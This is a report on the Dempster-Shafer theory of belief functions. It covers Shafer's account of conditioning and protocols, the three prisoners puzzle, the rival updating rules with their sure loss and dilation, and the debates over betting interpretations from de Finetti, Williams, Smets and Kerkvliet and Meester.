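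According to Shafer, conditioning is strictly justified only when there is a protocol for new information, meaning a set of rules that determine what a person may learn and when. A game of chance has one, because the players see the outcomes in order. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, points out that a protocol covers few events. For instance, three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order have 8 possible outcomes, which form 256 events. Only 15 of these events can describe everything a person has learned at some stage, counting the start and the end. A Bayesian may insist on conditioning on the fact that a person learned something as well as on what they learned. Shafer answers that this requires a probability model of the whole learning process, which people often cannot provide.

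Even without a protocol, he says, a Bayesian argument can still be persuasive in everyday problems if nothing systematically biases the choice of information. The guard's answers are biased because they always leave Art among the possible victims. Suppose the guard instead picked at random between the two prisoners who would go free, including Art if he was one of them. The guard would then say "Carl" half the time if Art was to die and half the time if Bob was. The answer "Carl" would raise Art's risk to exactly 1/2, the value given by Dempster's rule. There would be no paradox, because the guard might also have said "Art", which would have reduced the risk to 0.

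Shafer argues that the same bias makes Dempster's rule illegitimate here, since the rule requires independence, which excludes any systematic bias in how two items of evidence interact. On this view the wrong answer comes from misapplying the rule, but belief functions are still at a disadvantage to Bayesian probability. A Bayesian can fix the mistake by adding the guard's statement to the model, whereas the belief-function analysis above already includes the statement and still gives 1/2. To get 1/3, Art would have to split his mass between the guard's two possible answers, which means supplying q.

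Shafer blames the permanent compatibility relation, since chance decided who would die. He thinks the rule might be appropriate if the three probabilities of 1/3 came instead from a letter that decodes to "Art", "Bob" or "Carl" under three equally likely codes. The letter would be different in other repetitions, so the guard's habit of never naming Art would not consistently favour any one code. A Bayesian would object that Art knows which code yields his own name this time, and that the guard's habit matters to him now.

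Shafer says that the sandwich principle has no force outside probability, where conditioning has no agreed meaning. Even within probability, he finds it appealing only if a person is certain to learn either B or not-B. He admits that in that situation it is strange for a belief to stay low until news arrives that is bound to raise it. Paul is in that situation if Mary is going to answer, so Shafer's reply leaves Pearl's example largely intact.

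### Conditioning a whole family of distributions

Wilson also replies, with Shafer's endorsement, that families of distributions violate the sandwich principle too. The distributions that agree with what Art knows form a family, with one for each value of q. Before the guard answers, every distribution gives Art a risk of 1/3. After each is conditioned on the answer, the lowest probability is 0 and the highest is 1/2, whichever name the guard gives. The principle would therefore require the original lower probability to be 0, but it is 1/3.

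Wilson is right about the principle as Pearl words it, but Pearl's formula is weaker. It requires only that

Bel(A) ≥ the smaller of Bel(A | B) and Bel(A | not-B).

A family always satisfies this if we replace belief with lower probability. Gong and Meng prove that at least one possible answer must leave the family's lower probability no higher than it started. The lower probability can still fall after every answer, as Art's does. His guaranteed chance of going free drops from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever answer he gets. So a family does not lead anyone to pay for a useless answer in the way Pearl describes, although a cautious person might pay to avoid hearing one.

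Fagin and Halpern proposed a conditioning rule for belief functions that gives the same bounds as conditioning the whole family. Pearl writes it with a double bar to distinguish it from Dempster's:

Bel(A ‖ B) = Bel(A and B) / [Bel(A and B) + Pl(not-A and B)].

The formula assumes the worst case for A by giving as little probability as possible to the part of B inside A and as much as possible to the rest of B. For Art, Bel(A and B) is 0, because his third of the mass might all belong to the answer "Bob". The belief that he will die is therefore 0 after the answer "Carl", and the matching formula for plausibility gives 1/2. If the belief function is additive, this rule also reduces to Bayes's rule.

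The price is that the order of the evidence matters. As an illustration, suppose the masses are 0.4 on {a}, 0.2 on {b}, 0.2 on {c} and 0.2 on {c, d}. Someone then rules out both c and d:

| Order of the evidence | Fagin–Halpern belief in a | Dempster belief in a |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| d, then c | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| c, then d | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Every distribution in the original family makes a exactly twice as probable as b, so 0.67 is the only correct answer. The intermediate belief function keeps the bounds on each set but loses this ratio. Shafer points out that the problem disappears if one conditions the family itself and computes bounds only at the end. He also doubts that the order of learning should be irrelevant, because a protocol fixes that order. This defence seems weak here, since the final knowledge is the same in every row.

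Pearl also mentions that the rule doesn't cover uncertain evidence. One could average the results for B and not-B, weighted by the evidence. But if the evidence is evenly divided between A and not-A, this gives a belief of 1/2 in A whatever the belief was before, when such evidence should surely leave that belief unchanged.

### Three rules with different faults

Gong and Meng compare Dempster's conditioning with two alternatives. The generalized Bayes rule conditions every distribution in a family, as Fagin and Halpern's formula does for belief functions. The Geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977, keeps only the focal sets that lie entirely inside B. In Art's case it discards his own third of the mass, because that mass might belong to the other answer. The result is that he is certain to go free, whichever name he hears.

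Gong and Meng use "sure loss" for an update that moves a probability entirely above its original range whatever one learns, or entirely below it whatever one learns. Someone who bet at the old and new values could lose money whatever happened. Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule both cause sure loss in Art's case, in opposite directions. The generalized Bayes rule never causes sure loss, but it can widen a range whatever one learns, which Gong and Meng call dilation. Contraction, where the range narrows whatever one learns, is also suspicious because it seems to produce knowledge from nothing.

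Dempster's rule doesn't always contract, however. In an invented election poll, 40% of respondents give both their party and their preferred candidate, 20% give only their party, 20% only their candidate, and 20% neither. The answers divide evenly between two parties and between Clinton and Trump. Clinton's support among all respondents is between 30% and 70%. Learning a respondent's party, whichever it is, changes the range as follows:

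| Rule | Range for Clinton after learning the party |
|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 17% to 83% |
| Dempster | 29% to 71% |
| Geometric | 33% to 67% |

Here Dempster's rule dilates slightly and the Geometric rule contracts. Gong and Meng prove that when B and not-B are the only two things one could learn, if either rule dilates, the other contracts.

Another example, from the statistician Andrew Gelman, has the same mass function as Mary's sandwich. A boxer will fight a wrestler, and nobody knows anything about their chances. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then says that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule changes the boxer's chance from anything between 0 and 1 to exactly 1/2. The generalized Bayes rule leaves it anywhere between 0 and 1, and gives the coin's chance of heads the same range.

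Gong and Meng think either answer can be reasonable, depending on what the witness meant. If the witness saw both events and happened to notice that they matched, the generalized Bayes answer makes sense. If the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance must equal the coin's. The event is the same in both cases, so the choice of rule represents information about the source that the event leaves out.

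They also show that a decision can be clear even when the probability is not. Suppose the guard says "Carl" and offers to let Art exchange fates with Bob. Art's risk is q/(1 + q), which is at most 1/2, and Bob's is 1/(1 + q), which is at least 1/2. Art should therefore refuse, whatever the value of q. This is the Monty Hall problem with good and bad outcomes reversed. In that problem, a contestant chooses between two closed doors after the host has opened a third. Gong and Meng say that the right choice does not depend on the updating rule. But under Dempster's rule both men have a risk of 1/2, so the exchange looks harmless, whereas with a fair guard it would double Art's risk from 1/3 to 2/3.

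### The 2021 exchange and later work

In a comment on Gong and Meng (2021) in *Statistical Science*, Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) show that Dempster's conditioning is the same as keeping only the distributions that make the evidence most probable and applying Bayes's rule to them. When Art hears the answer "Carl", only the distribution with q = 1 remains.

They suggest a softer version, which keeps every distribution that gives the evidence at least a fraction α of its highest possible probability. When α = 0 this is the generalized Bayes rule, and when α = 1 it is Dempster's. With α = 0.6, q must be at least 0.2 after the answer "Carl", so Art's risk is between 1/6 and 1/2. With α = 0.9, the range is 0.44 to 0.50 after either answer, which again excludes his original 1/3. The compromise avoids this only if α is low enough, and the puzzle does not determine the value of α.

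Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, recommends the theory of lower previsions, a generalisation of lower probabilities that avoids all of these anomalies except dilation. Gong and Meng (2021), in *Rejoinder*, reply that Wheeler still prefers the generalized Bayes rule, which has a flaw they consider equally serious. Someone who starts in complete ignorance and updates by this rule can never learn anything. In the earlier medical test example, nobody knows how common the disease is. If the prevalence could be 0 or 1, the posterior probability of disease could still be 0 or 1 after any number of positive results.

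Augustin and Schollmeyer note that excluding extreme priors removes this difficulty. For instance, if the prevalence is between 1% and 99%, three independent positive results raise the lower bound on the posterior to 0.90. This range is a modest assumption in medicine, but it is no longer complete ignorance. Gong and Meng acknowledge that one of them had hoped for decades that Dempster's rule was the natural generalisation of Bayes's rule, and that studying the question ended this hope.

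Teddy Seidenfeld and coauthors presented dilation as the opposite of the "merging of opinions", in which Bayesians with different priors come to agree as they gather evidence. Stewart and Nielsen (2022) dispute this contrast in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* and distinguish the kind of uncertainty that matters for dilation from the kind that matters for merging.

Liu and Martin (2021), in *Comment*, favour their own inferential models, which they say give reliable conclusions without the risk of a sure loss. Gong and Meng object that requiring reliability sometimes leaves complete ignorance as the only acceptable answer. They also think the models do well on puzzles partly because the modeller already knows which answer looks sensible. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes how the approach departs from Fisher and Dempster. Like them, Martin and Liu start from an unseen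 quantity with known probabilities, such as an instrument's error. But they focus on the value it actually took and introduce imprecision about that value, whereas Dempster keeps the original probabilities.

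## Betting, decisions and what justifies each theory

A Bayesian can explain a posterior probability of 0.7, without saying where it came from, as a fair price of 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. Shafer's 1976 book gave no betting interpretation of belief or mass, and most of its early reviewers objected. If nobody can say how a person with a mass of 0.3 on {a, c} should bet, it is unclear what the 0.3 measures or why it should obey the theory's rules.

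### Two tickets and a sure loss

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for A as the one price at which that person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the enemy attacks at dawn and another pays $1 if it does not. If someone prices them at 40 and 70 cents, an opponent can sell that person both for $1.10 and pay out only $1. If the prices are 10 and 70 cents, the opponent can buy both for 80 cents and collect $1. Only prices that sum to $1 prevent such a sure loss, called a Dutch book. On larger frames, avoiding a Dutch book likewise requires all the prices to be additive. The spy's word BANANA gave beliefs of 0 in an attack and 2/3 in no attack, so anyone who bought and sold tickets at these prices could lose 33 cents whatever the enemy did.

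De Finetti extended the argument to conditional probabilities with a ticket whose price the seller refunds if a condition fails. Suppose a ticket on "BANANA arrives" costs 50 cents and one on "BANANA arrives and there is no attack" costs 40. A ticket on "no attack", refundable if BANANA does not arrive, must then cost 80 cents, the value that Bayes's rule gives. Shafer points out that this argument applies only to prices set before any word arrives. De Finetti simply asserted that the price should still be 80 cents after BANANA arrives.

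Arguments like this support Lindley's view that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. Larry Wasserman also treats the betting argument as a test of whether a theory makes sense, and has asked whether belief functions could pass a similar test. After years of thought, Shafer still found the argument a series of non sequiturs. He sees no reason why a person must name a single price for both buying and selling, or must gamble at all, particularly with people who may know more. In the eighteenth century a single price made sense because it was the fair price, at which a bettor would break even in the long run. De Finetti kept the single price but no longer based it on the long run.

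Once people may name separate prices, belief can serve as the highest buying price and plausibility as the lowest selling price. After BANANA these are:

| Ticket paying $1 if | Buys for at most | Sells for at least |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy attacks | 0 | 33 cents |
| The enemy does not attack | 67 cents | $1 |
| Either happens | $1 | $1 |

An opponent can't make a sure profit by selling this person the first two tickets, which brings in 67 cents and requires a $1 payout, or by buying them, which costs $1.33 and returns $1.

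These prices also give mass a meaning in money. The price of a certain dollar is 33 cents more than the total for the two separate tickets, although those tickets also pay exactly $1 between them, and this difference is the mass of 1/3 on the whole frame. In the mass function on {a, b, c} from the start of the report, a ticket on {a, b} is worth 35 cents to the buyer, while separate tickets on a and b are worth 10 and 5, and the 20-cent difference is the mass of 0.20 on {a, b}. So the mass on a single hypothesis is a buying price, and the mass on a pair is the extra that someone would pay for the pair as a package. With a posterior probability this extra is always zero, because the probabilities of a and b add up to the probability of {a, b}.

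### Williams's two questions

In his 1978 review of Shafer's book, Peter Williams asked what a degree of belief is, how to determine one, and why degrees of belief should obey Shafer's conditions. Williams thought betting could answer these questions for rival theories. Prices at which someone will either buy or sell a bet must be additive, while prices at which they will only buy must be the lower probabilities of some family of distributions. Belief functions are more general than additive probabilities but more restricted than lower probabilities. Shafer admitted in 1981 that no betting scheme seemed to exist in which avoiding a Dutch book gave exactly the belief functions.

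Shafer treats a degree of belief as a comparison between the evidence and a scale of examples. Saying that Betty's report gives a belief of 0.9 that a tree fell means that, of all the examples on the theory's scale, her report most resembles a coded message with a 0.9 chance of meaning that a tree fell. Shafer thinks people construct these numbers by studying the evidence, rather than already having them in mind, and that what 0.9 means depends on the scale they used.

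He replied to the second question that asking why belief functions have their particular form is like asking why a language has its grammar. Only functions of this form can be combined by Dempster's rule, and they are the ones that coded messages produce. He conceded that these reasons are internal to the theory and would not show that it is better than a more general one. He thought theories should be judged by comparing complete analyses of real problems to see which gives more insight.

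Shafer also disputed that the purpose of probability judgments is betting. People often want to understand something before they know what they want to do about it, and he thought they form many of their preferences only while choosing. Thinking about a bet did not help him weigh his evidence either, because he would start wondering how shrewd his opponent was.

One of his own comparisons shows what is at stake. The police trace a burglar to a rooming house with five roomers, and the evidence gives a belief of 0.95 that the burglar is one of them. Two of the roomers then produce airtight alibis. The belief-function analysis transfers the whole 0.95 to the other three. Shafer also analyses the case with a family of chance distributions in which the five roomers are equally likely to be guilty and the chance that one of them did it is at least 0.95. The lower probability that the burglar is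 among those without alibis then depends on how many have them:

| Roomers | With alibis | Belief in the rest | Lower probability of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Shafer objects that the second analysis depends on prior probabilities, which might be hard to justify if the roomers were less alike. But the last row seems to support the second analysis. If nineteen of twenty suspects turn out to be innocent, a sensible detective would begin to doubt that the trail led to the right house. The belief function does not reflect that doubt unless the detective enters it as further evidence.

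### Whether matching an example is enough

Laskey accepts that people may construct their probabilities by comparison with examples, and notes that some Bayesians had recommended this too. But she argues that a good match with an example justifies a conclusion only if there is also a compelling reason for how the theory treats that example. She thinks the Bayesian axioms supply that reason for examples in which chance generates the truth. Shafer relies on intuition about a coded message, an example complicated enough that people's intuitions may differ. Laskey concedes that every theory depends on intuition at some point.

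Shafer comes closest to giving such a reason in *Constructive Probability*. He says that adopting a belief function means judging the evidence to be like a model in which someone with a policy of buying tickets at the price Bel(A) will at least break even in the long run, over many independent coded messages. He adds that this is "not quite" a theorem, because it assumes that the choice of tickets is independent of the truth and of the codes.

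That assumption is not enough to protect the receiver on the 3,300 spy missions described earlier. Suppose the receiver buys a $1 ticket on "no attack" every time, paying 67 cents after each of the 1,200 BANANAs and 33 cents after each of the 2,100 CHERRYs. The tickets cost $1,500 but return $600, because the enemy stays in camp on only 600 missions. The receiver's choice of ticket never varies, so it can't depend on the truth or the code. The receiver loses money because the prices leave out the evidence each word gives about the code.

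Shafer closed this gap in 2010 by adding the judgement of irrelevance. If that judgement is right, nobody who sells tickets to the receiver at Bel(A) will multiply the money they risk by a large factor. (Shafer's sentence describes a strategy that buys at Bel(A), which seems to be a slip, because a buyer can get rich if A is true far more often than Bel(A).) Laskey's demand is therefore met when the judgement of irrelevance is sound, but matching the evidence to a coded message does not show that it is sound.

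### Smets's betting rates

Smets thought people could hold beliefs without underlying probabilities but would still need probabilities when they had to bet. His transferable belief model therefore separates holding beliefs from betting. At the "credal" level, a person's beliefs are represented by masses, which neither come from random codes nor bound an unknown distribution. When new information rules out some hypotheses, each mass transfers to the hypotheses that remain in its set. At the "pignistic" level, named after a Latin word for a wager, the person converts the masses into betting rates by dividing each mass equally among the members of its set.

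After the spy's message BANANA, half of the 1/3 mass on the whole frame goes to each hypothesis, so the betting rate is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 for no attack and 1/6 for an attack.

A Bayesian gets 5/6 by assuming that the messages {no} and Θ were equally likely beforehand, and that the enemy stays in camp half the time when the spy could not tell. These assumptions correspond to a = 1 and r = 1/2 in the earlier formula for the posterior, (2a + r)/(2a + 1). Other assumptions also give 5/6, such as a spy who seldom learns that there will be no attack (a = 0.1) and an enemy that usually stays in camp when she learns nothing (r = 0.8). With Laskey's second code book, equal priors and an even split give 7/8, while Smets's rate stays at 5/6 because the masses have not changed.

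There is also more than one way to treat the hypotheses equally. Smets divides the masses equally after the evidence is in. Combining a uniform prior on {yes, no} with the same masses by Dempster's rule gives a probability of 3/4 for no attack.

The rates also depend on how finely the frame divides the possibilities. If it lists attacks from the north and from the south separately, "no attack" gets a third of the uncommitted mass instead of half, and its rate falls from 5/6 to 7/9. The belief in no attack stays at 2/3. Uniform priors have the same problem, which is a traditional complaint against Bayesians who use them.

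The extra step can settle a decision. Suppose keeping the troops on alert overnight carries a loss of 1 unit and an attack on sleeping troops carries a loss of 4. At Smets's rate of 1/6, letting them sleep has an expected loss of 4/6, which is less than 1, so they should sleep. If the commander treats belief and plausibility as bounds, the chance of an attack is between 0 and 1/3, and the expected loss from sleeping is between 0 and 1.33. That range includes 1, so the bounds don't settle the choice, although a commander who guards against the worst case would keep the troops awake.

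Shafer rejected Smets's step. He said people should not pretend to have evidence they lack "simply to make our decision making look tidier". He also thought Smets had left belief without an adequate standard of comparison. Smets sometimes set degrees of belief equal to known frequencies, which provides a scale, but he did not use such examples to justify the theory's rules. Shafer's complaint about false evidence is fair, since nothing the spy sent supports an even split. But the commander has to act tonight, and Shafer's theory does not determine which action to take.

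### A Dutch book in two rounds

Smets's betting rates are additive, so no opponent can make a Dutch book from bets placed at one time. This protection does not extend to bets placed before and after new information arrives. An example from *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2015) illustrates the problem. The suspects are a father, a mother and their son. The evidence gives mass 0.9 to {father, mother} and 0.1 to {son}. If the culprit turns out to be a man, the 0.9 transfers to the father.

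Smets's rates are 0.45 for each parent and 0.10 for the son at first, and 0.90 for the father and 0.10 for the son after the news. Bayes's rule applied to the first set of rates would instead give the father 0.82 and the son 0.18. Suppose the bettor will trade at Smets's rates in both rounds and will certainly learn the culprit's sex in between. An opponent can then proceed as follows:

1. Before the news, sell the bettor a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if the son is guilty.
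2. Also sell the bettor a ticket for $4.50 that pays $10 if the mother is guilty.
3. If the culprit is a man, buy the first ticket back for $10. The second is worthless, so the opponent has gained $4.50.
4. If the culprit is the mother, pay $10 on the second ticket. The first is worthless, so the opponent has again gained $4.50.

Smets argued in 1993 that no Dutch book could be made against his model, even though it does not update by Bayes's rule. Paul Snow argued in 1998 that one could. The example supports Snow if the bettor must trade at the equal-division rates in both rounds. A bettor who expects the second round could refuse the first bets, or choose the first prices with the second round in mind, but those prices would then not come from dividing each mass equally. The same scheme works against anyone who plans to change two-way prices by a rule other than Bayes's, so the difficulty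 is not specific to belief functions.

### Prices that yield exactly the belief functions

Kerkvliet and Meester try to supply the betting interpretation that Williams had asked for. They reject Dempster's rule, which they think confuses independent evidence with independent phenomena, but they keep belief functions because these can express ignorance. If someone commits a crime on an island that no outsider could have reached, one can be certain that an inhabitant did it and still have zero belief in each particular inhabitant's guilt. A uniform prior would give each inhabitant some probability of guilt. Kerkvliet and Meester interpret a person's degree of belief in A as the highest price that person would pay for a ticket on A, and the person need not be willing to sell at that price.

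In their later paper, *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, Kerkvliet and Meester (2017) begin with three basic rules: a person accepts any bet that is sure to win, judges a bet by its proportions and not its size, and accepts two acceptable bets together. They concede that the last two rules describe a very idealised person, who would bet a million euros as readily as one. These rules exclude a sure loss. If the person also buys and sells every ticket at the same price, the prices must form a probability distribution. Without that requirement, the prices need only be lower probabilities.

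To narrow these down to belief functions, Kerkvliet and Meester add a condition on the guaranteed value of tickets. If a person knows only that the truth lies in some set S, the guaranteed value of a ticket is the least it could pay. Suppose that, for every S, the guaranteed values of the tickets in one collection add up to at least as much as those in another. Then the prices the person is willing to pay for the individual tickets in the first collection must also add up to at least as much as those in the second. Someone who knows nothing about the enemy may therefore pay $1 for a ticket on {yes, no} and nothing for a ticket on either hypothesis alone, since neither separate ticket guarantees anything.

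Together with the basic rules, the condition gives exactly the belief functions. It also fixes the price of any gamble X that pays X(θ) when θ is true:

Price of X = Σ m(A) × (the smallest X(θ) for θ in A), over all focal sets A.

For example, with the masses on {a, b, c} from the start of the report, a gamble that pays $3 on a, $1 on b and $2 on c is worth $1.65. Shafer had reached the same formula in 1981 by averaging the worst payoff under each decoded message. In both the betting argument and the coded-message argument, mass enters the price as the weight on a worst case.

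Whether a reasonable person must accept the extra condition is doubtful. Kerkvliet and Meester give an example of prices that break it, which one can picture as follows. A number from 1 to 4 comes either from a fair four-sided die or from a fair coin marked 1 and 2, and nobody knows which. A cautious buyer pays the lowest possible chance of winning for each ticket:

| Ticket | Chance with the die | Chance with the coin | Price |
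|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 cents |
| {2, 4} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 cents |
| {2, 3, 4} | 3/4 | 1/2 | 50 cents |
| {2} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 25 cents |

The first two tickets together always pay the same as the last two, but they cost $1 while the last two cost 75 cents, which violates the condition. Yet the buyer's prices follow from what the buyer knows, and no opponent can use them to guarantee a profit. The authors themselves say that any requirement beyond avoiding a guaranteed loss is debatable. Shafer's 1981 remark therefore still stands, because avoiding a Dutch book is not enough to single out belief functions.

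The 2015 proof was also flawed because it assumed, as Kyburg did, that the inequality for pairs of propositions is enough. Dalkey's three events disprove this. The 2017 proof avoids the problem by using the inequalities for any number of propositions.

Neither version justifies updating. The theorem is about prices at one time, and the 2017 paper leaves conditional belief for later work. The 2015 calculus drops Dempster's rule but keeps Dempster's conditioning as a separate rule, so it leads to the same sure loss in the three prisoners puzzle.

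Wasserman also asked what happens to belief functions as data accumulate. Shafer replied that if plausibilities are proportional to likelihoods, the usual belief-function methods agree with Bayesian ones in large samples. Kerkvliet and Meester prove a law of large numbers of a different kind. As the number of independent repetitions grows, the belief that A will occur with a frequency of at least Bel(A) − ε approaches 1 for every ε > 0, and no bound higher than Bel(A) has this property.

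Their casino example shows what this means for a bettor. A croupier tosses a fair coin and, with probability p, gets the chance to change the result. Nobody knows how the croupier uses these chances. If p is 0.2, heads and tails each have mass 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 is assigned to {heads, tails}. Someone who repeatedly buys a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 40 cents will break even in the long run if the croupier always turns heads into tails, and will do better otherwise. This guarantee depends on a permanent compatibility relation, which Betty's report lacks. Kerkvliet and Meester acknowledge that independent repetitions often make little sense in legal cases.
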